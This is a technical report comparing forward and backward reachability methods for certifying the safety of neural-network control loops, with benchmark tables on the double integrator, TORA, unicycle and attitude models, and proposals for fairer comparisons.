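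The result is independent of the assumed region only if the relaxation is reasonably tight. If the slack is half the region's half-width instead of a tenth, the same calculation gives $r_{\text{new}} = 0.1 + r_{\text{old}}$. The new bound is looser than the old one, so the set never shrinks and the answer is the region the user assumed. Splitting the region into smaller pieces could allow the set to shrink, and Everett and colleagues note that their refinement can be combined with such splitting.

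### The double-integrator ablation and its price

Everett and colleagues tested the algorithm's components one at a time on the double integrator, over five backward steps and with the same small network as the earlier papers. Adding five refinement passes to BReach-LP made its boxes much tighter, but further passes did not help. Using the target's facets as bounding directions, again with five passes, gave nearly exact sets for the first three steps and somewhat loose ones for the last two. Relaxing over polytopes then tightened the last two considerably. The full algorithm's error at the final step was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's, with a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds and without splitting any set.

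An earlier experiment suggests that slanted shapes alone would not have been enough. In their work on partitioning, Rober and colleagues replaced the upright boxes with rotated rectangles and split the backreachable sets ever more finely. The error still leveled off, as it had with upright boxes.

The factor of 371 is not comparable with the errors reported earlier for BReach-LP, HyBReach-LP and ReBReach-LP. Those errors are relative to the tightest upright box around the true set, whereas the measure Everett and colleagues use for DRIP divides the excess area by the area of the true set. In the braking example, where the tightest box has area 1.25, the computed box has an error of 0.62 by the older measure and 3.06 by DRIP's. The tightest box would score 0 by the older measure but 1.5 by DRIP's, which is the lowest error any method restricted to boxes could achieve. Part of the improvement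 therefore comes from abandoning boxes, which removes error that the older measure did not count.

The drawback is that the number of facets grows rapidly. A two-dimensional box has four facets. At the first step, each pass adds one facet for every facet of the target, so five passes give up to 24. All 24 become bounding directions at the next step, which can end with 124 facets. The limits for the third, fourth and fifth steps are 624, 3,124 and 15,624. In general, the count can grow in proportion to $n_{\text{iters}}^{\,T}$, where $n_{\text{iters}}$ is the number of passes and $T$ is the number of steps.

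In higher dimensions, a polytope can have far more corners than facets. A polygon has as many corners as sides, but starting from a box-shaped target in six dimensions, five passes can produce a polytope with up to 72 facets in one step, and a polytope with 72 facets can have 54,672 corners. Each corner becomes an input to the extra layer. DRIP-HPoly avoids listing the corners, but its bounds are looser. Everett and colleagues also suggest replacing the latest polytope with a simpler shape of fixed size, which would stop the growth but bring back some wrapping error. They found this unnecessary for their two examples, but both have only two state variables, and their ground-robot certificate needed only one step.

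### Using the target to tighten the bounds on each neuron

DRIP feeds information about the target back to the region of states, while *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) feeds it back to every neuron. Affine bounds on a network depend on the range of inputs that each ReLU might receive, which ordinary verifiers compute layer by layer from the input domain. In a backward problem, this domain is just the set of valid states, so Kotha and colleagues call the resulting bounds "almost vacuous".

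The INVPROP algorithm also uses the requirement that the output lie in the target. For example, suppose the input to a single ReLU could range from −10 to 10. The tightest affine upper bound then lies 5 above the true output at an input of zero. If the target allows only outputs up to 1, the input cannot exceed 1 either. Over the range from −10 to 1, the gap at zero is only 0.91.

In a deeper network, a tighter range for one neuron can tighten the ranges in the layers both before and after it. INVPROP therefore sweeps repeatedly from the last hidden layer to the input until the bounds stop improving. At ten steps back on the double integrator, the repeated sweeps narrowed the neuron ranges in the second hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the final set by about four orders of magnitude. Compared with the methods of Rober and colleagues, INVPROP produced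 sets 2,500 times tighter on the double integrator and 257 times tighter on the six-dimensional quadrotor, and ran 2.5 and 3.29 times as fast, respectively. The control policy had not changed, so the gains in tightness show how much of the earlier looseness came from the verifier. INVPROP still needs a bounded input domain, so its sets, like those of the other methods, are valid only under the assumed bounds.

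### Refinement for nonlinear plants

DRIP requires a linear plant. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) extends hybrid zonotopes to nonlinear plants. The computed sets are over-approximations in that case, and the paper proposes a refinement procedure to tighten them. Akinwande and colleagues extended DRIP's loop in 2026 and called the result DRiPy.

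DRiPy starts from the whole operating region. It bounds the nonlinear dynamics with piecewise-linear surfaces, encodes the network, and solves two mixed-integer programs per state variable to obtain a smaller box. It then recomputes the bounds over that box and repeats. It stops after ten passes, or earlier if a pass shrinks the volume by less than about 1%. It adopts DRIP's refinement but uses only boxes, not DRIP's slanted sets.

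Akinwande and colleagues credit DRIP with removing the need for control limits. This slightly overstates what DRIP does, since it still uses the limits to build its first box, but DRiPy does remove the need for them. Akinwande and colleagues also argue that tight control limits are often hard to obtain, and they had to search for suitable ones to run HyBReach-MILP, the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues.

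The three plants compared are TORA (a cart with a rotating actuator), a unicycle model of a car, and the orientation of an aircraft. Each analysis goes five symbolic steps back from the avoid set. The table gives the volumes for the smallest of each plant's three controllers. The target volumes and the last column follow from the avoid sets in the paper's appendix.

| Plant | State variables | Target | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, unrefined | DRiPy, refined | Refined set / target |
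|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 0.0256 | 0.144 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 1.6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 4.02 | 1,840 | 151 | 40 | 10 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 0.000432 | 373,000 | 25,700 | 125 | 290,000 |

The HyBReach-MILP figures for the last two plants reflect the time limit more than the method. Each solver call had a limit of 900 seconds. When a solver runs out of time, it returns the best bound it has proved so far, which is valid but can be far from the optimum. HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time on these plants, and on attitude control it also used a coarser model of the dynamics because the standard setting timed out. On TORA, where every tool finished within ten seconds, HyBReach-MILP produced a smaller set than unrefined DRiPy, as expected from its more precise model of the dynamics.

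The two DRiPy columns differ only in the domain, and refining it reduced the volume about fourfold on TORA and the unicycle and about 200-fold on attitude control. Refinement also increased the running time from 61 to 1,898 seconds on the unicycle and from 78 to 1,166 seconds on attitude control. It needed far fewer passes on the medium unicycle controller, where it took 125 seconds.

Even the refined sets can be much larger than their targets. The attitude set grew by a factor of 290,000 over half a second of simulated time, equivalent to lengthening each side of a six-dimensional box roughly eightfold. Some of this growth may be real, since more states may lead into the target than the target contains, but the paper has no samples of the true sets to show how much is error. The refined box still occupies only 0.02% of the operating region, whereas HyBReach-MILP's box fills 63% of it.

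Refining several steps jointly also requires a separate domain for each step, because a box that contains every state five steps before the target may not contain every state four steps before it. The two-step formula in the paper uses the same symbol $D$ for both domains. If an implementation used a single shared domain and shrank it using bounds on the earliest state alone, it could discard real paths to the target, and the result would no longer be an over-approximation.

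The unicycle benchmark's operating region does not contain its initial set, although the paper's definition requires it to. The appendix gives a region with speeds from −1 to 1, but the initial speeds lie between 1.5 and 1.51. This may be a misprint. If it is not, a purely backward safety test would always pass, even if the car drove into the obstacle, because no set inside the region could intersect an initial set outside it.

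## Whether splitting the initial set gives forward analysis the same result

Forward analysis failed on the ground robot because one convex shape per step had to cover both the trajectories that pass above the obstacle and those that pass below it. An engineer could instead split the initial box, analyse each piece separately and check each result against the obstacle. If every result avoided the obstacle, forward analysis would certify the robot too, and the best experiment supporting backward analysis would be much weaker evidence.

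Rober and colleagues expected splitting the initial set to work only if it were "split perfectly along the decision boundary" between the two groups, and did not report trying it. Their failing run may already have included a rough version of this split. The control case divided the initial box into a 4 by 4 grid, and they describe the failing case as identical except for the box's position. If the failing case used the same grid, forward analysis failed even with a cut exactly along the horizontal axis, where the vector field changes direction.

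### The forward set bends but never splits

The following argument is this report's own. It relies on the forward set staying connected at every step, which it does because the loop is continuous and the initial box is connected.

The two robots from the earlier example start on either side of the axis. If the network follows the vector field closely, they are at about (−0.8, 4.1) and (−0.8, −4.1) after seven steps. By continuity, some robot that starts between them is at height zero at that step. In a safe loop, that robot is not inside the obstacle, so it is to the left or right of it.

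An upright box that misses the square obstacle lies entirely above it, below it, to its left or to its right. No such box can contain two of these three robots. Covering the forward set at step seven with boxes that miss the obstacle therefore takes at least three, but a perfect cut produces only two pieces.

So with boxes, a perfect cut is neither sufficient nor necessary. A piece that straddles the dividing line is harmless if it is thin enough that all its robots stay on the left of the obstacle until the end of the horizon.

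The argument does not apply to a controller that picks one of a few fixed commands, because its output jumps between them. Its forward set can split in two, and cutting the initial set where the command changes would then separate the two branches.

### How thin the middle piece has to be

The trained network's behaviour near the axis isn't published in enough detail to calculate the required thickness, but a simplified model gives a rough estimate. It keeps the vector field and replaces the jump in vertical velocity with a linear ramp between heights of −0.1 and 0.1. Inside the ramp, each step multiplies a robot's height by five or six. In this model, only robots that start within about 0.00007 of the axis are sure to remain left of the obstacle for all nine steps.

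The initial box is one unit tall, so a uniform grid would need about 7,000 rows. Repeatedly halving only the pieces next to the axis would take about 28 pieces. Five pieces would be enough if the cuts were at heights of ±0.00005 and ±0.005. These counts assume the tightest possible box around each piece's true set, so a real verifier would need more.

The result is very sensitive to the ramp. If the ramp runs from −0.5 to 0.5, about 40 rows are enough. The horizon also matters. With the steep ramp, each extra step multiplies the number of uniform rows by five or six but adds only about five pieces to the halving scheme.

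Halving works this well because the dividing line in the stand-in is horizontal. A learned line would vary slightly in height. If its height changed by 0.01 between the left and right edges of the box, no single thin row would contain it, and covering it would take at least 70 thin cells side by side. Rober and colleagues were therefore right that the cut is difficult, but it is difficult because of the computation it takes, and a verifier that concentrates its cuts can avoid most of that computation.

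Shapes with slanted faces make the problem much easier. After nine steps, the convex hull of the stand-in's upper half stretches from near (−2, 0) to near (2, 5.3), and its lower edge passes about 0.4 above the obstacle's nearest corner. One perfect cut would therefore be enough for nine steps with tight convex hulls, but by step eleven the hull overlaps that corner. The forward method of Everett and colleagues can already bound a set in any chosen direction, and its running time grows linearly with the number of faces. Hybrid zonotopes would need no cut, because they can represent the whole horseshoe.

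### What splitting gained on the double integrator

Everett and colleagues gave two ways to split the initial set. The first divides it into a uniform grid, runs the full forward analysis from each cell and takes the union of the results at every step.

The second uses simulation to decide where to cut. It simulates the control loop from random starting states and records the smallest and largest value of each state variable at each step, which gives a sampled box for each step. It runs the forward analysis on the whole initial set, then repeatedly takes the piece whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the sampled boxes, cuts it in half and analyses both halves. A piece whose sets already lie inside the sampled boxes needs no more cuts.

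The table shows the effect of splitting the initial set into 16 pieces on the double integrator over five steps. Errors are again relative to the tightest upright box around simulated states. Reach-SDP is an older forward method based on semidefinite programming, which takes more computation than linear programming.

| Forward method | Pieces | Final error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 1 | 1,590 | 0.017 s |
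| Reach-LP | 16 | 34 | 0.263 s |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 207 | 42.6 s |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 12 | 670 s |

Splitting the initial set made Reach-LP 47 times as accurate, with about 15 times the computation. With splitting, Reach-LP was also about six times as accurate as unsplit Reach-SDP and took less than a hundredth of the time.

These gains come from tighter relaxations over smaller domains, not from separating two branches, because the double integrator's controller steers every state towards the same resting point. On the ground robot, the simulation-guided rule could stop splitting too early. Its sampled box would stretch from the robots above the obstacle to the robots below, so it would contain the obstacle. A piece's computed set could then cover the obstacle and still lie entirely within the box, in which case the rule would not split that piece.

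### Refining only where a set meets an obstacle

Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, used the obstacles to decide which steps need more computation. Their algorithm, CARV, works forward and computes one box per step with quick concrete analysis. It accepts a loose box as long as the box touches no obstacle. When a box touches one, CARV recomputes it symbolically from an earlier set, at most $k_{\max}$ steps back. If the new box still touches an obstacle, CARV rebuilds a chain of symbolic sets from the initial set, in jumps of $k_{\max}$ steps.

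In the main test, a robot drives at constant speed past two circular obstacles while a neural network controls its turning rate. The state has three variables (two position coordinates and a heading), and the horizon is 52 steps. Rober and How also made the problem harder by enlarging both obstacles from their original radii of 2.2 and 1.6.

| Forward method | Time on the original problem | Certified | Largest increase in radius certified |
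|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the initial set | 540 s | yes | 0.11 |
| Symbolic from the start | out of memory | no | – |
| Symbolic every 10 steps | 9.71 s | no | – |
| CARV, $k_{\max} = 10$ | 9.32 s | yes | 0.20 |

Splitting worked here, but it required a 6 by 6 by 18 grid, which Rober and How found by trial and error. Over 52 steps, the 648 cells took 33,696 set computations and used all 32 GB of the computer's memory. CARV needed no symbolic computation until step 35, when a box first touched the second obstacle. With $k_{\max} = 24$, it certified an increase of 0.29, close to the limit of 0.33 for any method that encloses each set in an upright box.

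CARV's advantage over splitting grows with the number of state variables. Rober reports in the thesis proposal that CARV certified a six-dimensional nonlinear quadrotor in 32 seconds, while splitting the initial set failed to certify it.

The 2022 papers recommended backward analysis for constraints such as obstacles in the middle of a vehicle's path, so CARV narrows the case for it. However, Rober and How did not test CARV on a set that spreads around both sides of an obstacle. No setting of $k_{\max}$ could certify the hardest example, the original ground robot, because CARV keeps one box per step and the robot needs at least three.

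CLIPPER is better suited to this case because it can split the set at a later step. Akinwande and colleagues give each resulting cell its own regions for relaxing the network, which are smaller than the parent's. On the ground robot, a later cut would let a verifier use cells of ordinary size instead of microscopic ones. In the stand-in with the steep ramp, the middle piece is 0.00014 units tall at the start but about 0.18 by step four. However, the box at step four also contains states that no trajectory visits, and some of those could cause false alarms.

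### Backprojection sets that do split

Backward analysis has a similar problem with gaps, but here the sets themselves can be disconnected, because a loop that folds the state space maps several separate regions to the same target.

An invented loop on a line shows this:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5 + 0.5\,|x_t|.$$

A ReLU network can produce the control for this loop exactly, because $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. Every trajectory settles at 1. Let the initial set run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the unsafe set from 1.4 to 1.6. Forward analysis easily certifies the loop, since the state lies between 0.5 and 0.75 after one step and never exceeds 1 later. The states that reach the unsafe set in one step lie between 1.8 and 2.2 or between −2.2 and −1.8. A single interval containing both regions also contains the initial set, so backward analysis is inconclusive.

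This gap is much easier to handle than the one in the forward direction, where a middle piece was always left over. No state between −1.8 and 1.8 leads into the unsafe set, so a cut anywhere in that range separates the two regions completely.

The published backward methods don't take full advantage of this. Rober and colleagues split the backreachable set and bound each piece separately, but HyBReach-LP then encloses all the results in one rectangle before the next step. Splitting tightens the outer edges of that rectangle but leaves the gap inside it. Guided partitioning has the same limitation as the forward version, because it makes no cuts inside the rectangle that bounds the sampled states.

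The hybrid method of Rober and colleagues also splits the target and keeps one box for each piece. Splitting helps when different parts of the target have predecessors in different places. It would not help in the example above, because each half of the unsafe interval still has predecessors on both sides of zero. The verifier would instead have to keep the pieces of the backreachable set separate from one step to the next, and the number of pieces could multiply at every step.

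A connected but curved backprojection set is harder to handle. If it wraps around the initial set, any single box that encloses it also overlaps the initial set, however tight the relaxation is. The splits then have to follow the curve, as they would in forward analysis.

### How the number of pieces grows with dimension

A uniform grid with $k$ cuts' worth of cells per state variable has $k^n$ cells for $n$ variables in either direction. A forward analysis with such a grid makes $k^n$ set computations per step. The hybrid backward method multiplies two grids, one over the target and one over the backreachable set. With $|\mathcal{Q}|$ target pieces, $|\mathcal{S}|$ pieces of each backreachable set and $\tau$ steps, it solves

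$$N_{LP} = 2\,n\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{Q}|\,\tau$$

linear programs to compute the backprojection boxes.

The error depends as much on how the pieces are distributed as on how many there are. Rober and colleagues compared two arrangements on the double integrator. The first left the target whole and split the backreachable set into 144 pieces. The second split the target 4 by 4 and used nine pieces of the backreachable set for each part. Both have 144 pieces per step and, by the formula, need 2,880 linear programs over five steps. The second brought the error close to zero, while the first reached a minimum error that more cuts could not reduce. The same density in six dimensions would require $12^6$, or about three million, pieces per step.

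Forward analysis can need fewer cuts when some starting values are known precisely. The six-dimensional quadrotor in the backward experiments starts with each velocity known to within 0.02 or better, but with positions known only to within 0.25. Dividing each position range into five and leaving the velocity ranges whole would give $5^3 = 125$ pieces, compared with 15,625 for the uniform backward grid, which also had to divide the velocities, and 750 for the guided one. This advantage may not last, because the forward set can spread in all six variables as the vehicle moves. Nobody has published a forward run on that quadrotor's obstacle problem.

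Newer verifiers can split on neurons as well as state variables. Albool and Shoukry's backward method processes the pieces with the largest estimated volume first and chooses the kind of split with the greater estimated improvement. Splitting each of $p$ neurons into low, middle and high ranges would create $3^p$ cases, but their method splits each neuron only where all the previous ones are in their middle ranges, which leaves at most $2p + 1$. CLIPPER can also split on neurons in forward analysis, so neither direction has to rely on grids whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

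## Direct comparisons on cart, car and aircraft benchmarks

The 2022 ground-robot experiment compared the two directions over nine steps on a plant with two state variables. Akinwande and colleagues have since timed forward analysis on three nonlinear plants with four or six state variables, then replaced the last few forward steps with backward ones, a combined strategy they call FABRIC. They did not run backward analysis alone over a full horizon, so their results show whether a few backward steps help forward analysis, but not which direction works better alone.

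### Joining the two directions

FABRIC divides a horizon of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the initial set and $B$ backward steps from the unsafe set, so that $T = F + B$. Its safety test has two conditions:

$$\mathcal{R}_t \cap X_T = \emptyset \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, F, \qquad \mathcal{R}_F \cap \bigl(\mathcal{P}_0 \cup \mathcal{P}_{-1} \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{P}_{-B}\bigr) = \emptyset.$$

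Suppose the vehicle enters the unsafe set at step $s$. If $s$ is at most $F$, one of the forward sets intersects the unsafe set and the test fails. If $s$ is larger, the vehicle's state at step $F$ leads into the unsafe set $s - F$ steps later. That state lies in both $\mathcal{R}_F$ and $\mathcal{P}_{-(s-F)}$, so the test fails again. As before, over-approximations are safe to use.

Splitting the horizon between forward and backward analysis can certify a loop that neither direction certifies alone. For example, suppose the earlier halving loop starts in the interval from 7 to 9 and runs for three steps, with a slack of one tenth of the relaxation domain's radius. The unsafe interval is from 1.21 to 1.41.

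- Three forward steps give an interval from 0.784 to 1.216, which overlaps the unsafe one.
- Three backward steps give, at best, an interval from 8.92 to 12.04, which overlaps the initial one.
- Two forward steps give 1.64 to 2.36, and one backward step gives 2.37 to 2.87. These do not overlap, and the earlier forward intervals also miss the unsafe one, so the loop is safe.

The margin is only 0.01, and it arises because each chain accumulates error over only part of the horizon. The published experiments measured only running time, not this benefit.

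The same group had proposed the strategy two months earlier in a short paper that reported no results, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026). For every purpose, including obstacles, that paper used the set of states that *must* reach the target. The FABRIC paper corrects this by using the "may" set for obstacles.

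Akinwande and colleagues also cite a 2025 conference paper by Wang and colleagues that combines forward and backward analysis to refine the domain for linear plants. A trajectory from the initial set to the unsafe set has to lie in both the forward and the backward set at every step, so the relaxation only needs to hold where the two sets overlap.

### Times on the three systems

The systems come from the annual ARCH competition for verification tools, but the controllers are new and were trained to imitate a model predictive controller. Each system has a small, a medium and a large controller, with half, the same and twice the number of neurons in the competition's controller.

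TORA, the cart with a rotating actuator, runs for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The unicycle car runs for 50 steps of 0.2 seconds, and the aircraft attitude model for 10 steps of 0.1 seconds. The forward-only baseline is OvertPoly, which the combined runs also use for their forward steps. For the avoid property, the combined runs use DRiPy with refinement for the backward steps.

| System and controller | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | Combined, avoid | Combined, reach |
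|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 15 + 5 | 2.0 s | 6.4 s | 10.9 s |
| TORA, large | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Unicycle, small | 47 + 3 | 1,303 s | 292 s | 281 s |
| Unicycle, large | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Attitude, small | 8 + 2 | 6,980 s | 4,001 s | 8,365 s |
| Attitude, large | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

For the avoid property, the combination made the unicycle analysis 4.5 to 7 times as fast and the attitude analysis about 1.7 times as fast, but it made the TORA analysis take about three times as long.

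The TORA result has little to do with either direction's accuracy, because its avoid property would hold with any controller. The network turns only the arm, which can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.01 per step. In the plane of cart position and velocity, the starting point lies at least 0.85 from the origin, and the spring's motion does not reduce that distance. Ignoring disturbances, 20 steps of the arm's pushes could bring the point no closer than about 0.72, and the whole avoid set lies within 0.28 of the origin. A forward analysis confirms the property in two seconds, so backward steps can only add time.

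The reach property requires the vehicle to arrive in a goal set. For this, the backward part needs an under-approximation, and the forward set at step $F$ must fit inside it. CRISP, the method used here, draws samples from an over-approximation and keeps those that lead into the goal. It fits a box inside their convex hull, then runs a forward analysis to confirm that the whole box reaches the goal. If the check fails, it tries again with a smaller region. These repeated checks explain why the attitude model took longer with the combination than without it.

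Under-approximations can also be very small. Over five steps on the small attitude controller, CRISP's box had a volume of 0.0007, compared with 1 for the goal. Akinwande and colleagues also reimplemented an earlier tool for this task, from *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026), and it found no set with nonzero volume on either the unicycle or the attitude model.

A single forward run proves both properties, but the backward part needs a separate run for each. For the small unicycle, the table's two combined times add up to 573 seconds, less than half the forward time. For the small attitude controller, they add up to 12,366 seconds, about 1.8 times the forward time. Computing the shared forward steps only once could reduce these totals.

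### Where the saved time comes from

On the small unicycle controller, FABRIC replaced the last three forward steps, 6% of the horizon, with backward steps and took 78% less time than the forward-only run. Its 47 forward steps and the backward steps together took 292 seconds. Unless the two runs handled the first 47 steps very differently, the last three forward steps therefore added at least 1,011 seconds to the forward-only run.

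The likely reason is that the solver handles several steps jointly. FABRIC keeps four of the five ten-step blocks that the group used on this car in 2025, shortens the last one to seven steps and covers the remaining three steps backward. If the forward-only run used the 2025 blocks, its last block took more than three times as long as the first four together. All five blocks are equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. The forward boxes may have become so loose by step 40 that many more neurons could be either on or off, which would make the optimisation harder. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break down its running times.

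A forward-only analysis could also shorten the last block, by enclosing the forward set in a box at step 47 and analysing the last three steps separately. Akinwande and colleagues do not report such a run, which would show how much of the saving comes from the shorter block and how much from the change of direction. The extra box would add some wrapping error, but FABRIC also uses a box at that step. The speedup is therefore good evidence that shortening the forward chain helps, but weaker evidence that working backward does.

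The unicycle's printed operating region excludes the car's initial speed. If the car is still faster than the limit of 1 at step 47, no backward set confined to that region can contain its state, and the second condition of the test would then hold trivially.

### Why most of the horizon stays forward

Akinwande and colleagues used forward steps for at least 75% of every horizon. They expect backward steps to take more computation than the same number of forward steps, because the backward problem contains the forward one. Both problems encode the plant and the network as constraints that link each state to the next. A forward step starts from a known box, and if that box is small, few ReLUs can switch within it. A backward step starts from the whole operating region, where far more ReLUs can switch, and adds the constraint that the next state must be in the target.

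Refinement then repeats the work, with up to 80 mixed-integer programs for the unicycle and 120 for the attitude model.

The paper's separate test of DRiPy, which analysed five steps jointly from the avoid set, allows a rough check of this expectation. The next table compares average times per step for the small controllers. The last column gives the ratio of the avoid set's volume to the initial set's volume.

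| System | Forward, per step | Backward, per step | Avoid set / initial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.10 s | 1.03 s | 256 |
| Unicycle | 26 s | 380 s | 16 million |
| Attitude | 698 s | 233 s | 0.43 |

A backward step took on average 10 to 15 times as long as a forward one on TORA and the unicycle, but only a third as long on the attitude model. The attitude model is also the only one of the three whose avoid set is smaller than its initial set. This fits the earlier argument that starting from the smaller set is an advantage, but one system is weak evidence. The averages also give only a rough comparison, because the backward test allowed 900 seconds per solver call and the forward test allowed 600.

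Fast backward steps do not necessarily lead to a proof. The refined attitude set was already far larger than its target after five steps, and a larger backward set is more likely to intersect the forward set. The time per step also rises with the number of steps in a joint analysis. Five backward steps on the small unicycle controller took longer than the forward analysis of all 50 steps, while FABRIC's three backward steps took less than 292 seconds.

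### Forward tools in the ARCH competition

The competition does not compare forward and backward reachability. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five entrants and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four, but neither describes any entrant as analysing the closed loop backward. The software behind one entrant, JuliaReach, can propagate sets backward through a network, but the network is only one part of the loop.

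The competition does show what other forward methods achieve on related problems. These are the 2026 times for the three tools that, like FABRIC, hold each control constant until the next time step. (The fourth, immrax, lets the network react continuously.)

| Competition problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA: stay inside a box for 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 65.6 s |
| Unicycle: reach a small region within 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
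| Attitude: avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |

We can infer little about FABRIC from the attitude times, because its initial set has a billion times the volume of the competition's. The unicycle allows a closer comparison, since the initial set and the 10 seconds of motion are the same, and the medium controller has the same number of neurons. On that controller, OvertPoly took 1,158 seconds and FABRIC took 260 for the avoid property, so adding backward steps to OvertPoly made it 4.5 times as fast. The competition tools, however, were more than 100 times as fast as OvertPoly.

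Differences between the two tests could account for part of this gap. The networks and computers differ, and the competition models the car in continuous time. The goals differ too, since in the competition the car has to reach a region around the origin, where FABRIC places the avoid set. JuliaReach needed high precision to prove this because the car arrives only at the last moment, and it split the initial set into 21 boxes. Even so, the gap suggests that the choice of forward method matters more on this car than a few backward steps.

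Some of the competition's problems would put a backward tool at a disadvantage. On TORA, the initial ranges are 0.1 wide and the unsafe set is everything outside a box, so the backward analysis would start from an unbounded set. The unicycle problem requires an under-approximation. The absence of backward entrants is therefore weaker evidence about error growth than about which tools exist and which problems suit them.

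### What a fair comparison would hold equal

FABRIC's comparison uses the same method and settings to bound the nonlinear dynamics in both directions, encloses both sets of results in boxes, and limits each solver call to 600 seconds. But this limit does not give both directions the same total time, because refinement makes many more calls. The limit also affects accuracy when a solver runs out of time. A fairer test would give each direction the same total time and compare the resulting sets, or require the same accuracy and compare the times.

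Accuracy should also be measured in a way that does not favour either direction. The distance between the computed set and the set it has to avoid would be more informative than relative error, provided that it is measured at the same time step in both directions. Relative error makes forward analysis look worse in a contracting loop. On the double integrator, it is 1,590 for the forward method Reach-LP without splitting and 24.5 for the backward method BReach-LP.

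Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, provide a way to hold the abstraction itself equal. They study loops in which recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, model both the plant and the controller. Their method computes one set of state pairs,

$$\mathcal{S}_t = \{\, (x_0, x_t) : x_0 \in X \,\},$$

where $x_t$ is the state that the loop reaches from $x_0$ after $t$ steps. To obtain the forward set, the method keeps the pairs whose first state lies in the initial set and reads off the second. To obtain the backward set, it keeps the pairs whose second state lies in the target and reads off the first.

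The user chooses how many ReLUs the method represents exactly. It ranks the neurons that could switch by the area between the ReLU and its triangular relaxation, keeps those with the largest areas exact and relaxes the rest. Both directions then use the same relaxed set of pairs, and their descriptions are equally large except for the parts describing the initial set and the target. The forward and backward tests must also give the same result, since each passes exactly when $\mathcal{S}_t$ contains no pair that starts in the initial set and ends in the target. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) presents an earlier method for linear plants that also computes both directions from one kind of network description. Users can trade accuracy for speed by merging similar neurons and relaxing some of the ReLUs.

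Using the same abstraction for both directions removes an advantage that forward analysis normally has. The shared relaxation must hold over the whole operating region $X$, while forward analysis alone would need one that holds only over states reachable from the initial set. A comparison of the directions as engineers would use them should therefore use relaxation domains chosen separately for each direction, but start from the same operating region and report how much the result changes when that region grows.

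The test should also vary the sizes of the initial and unsafe sets, since each direction benefits from a small starting set. For each pair of sizes, it could move the meeting point along the horizon, from an entirely forward analysis to an entirely backward one, while keeping the number of steps in each joint analysis the same. $F$ and $B$ are already adjustable in FABRIC, but Akinwande and colleagues published one split per system and left finding the best one to future work.

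Differences in software would still limit what could be concluded from the running times. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach's time on the unicycle fell from 16 seconds to 7 between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, mainly because its developers rewrote the underlying libraries. That improvement is larger than the one from using backward steps on the attitude model.
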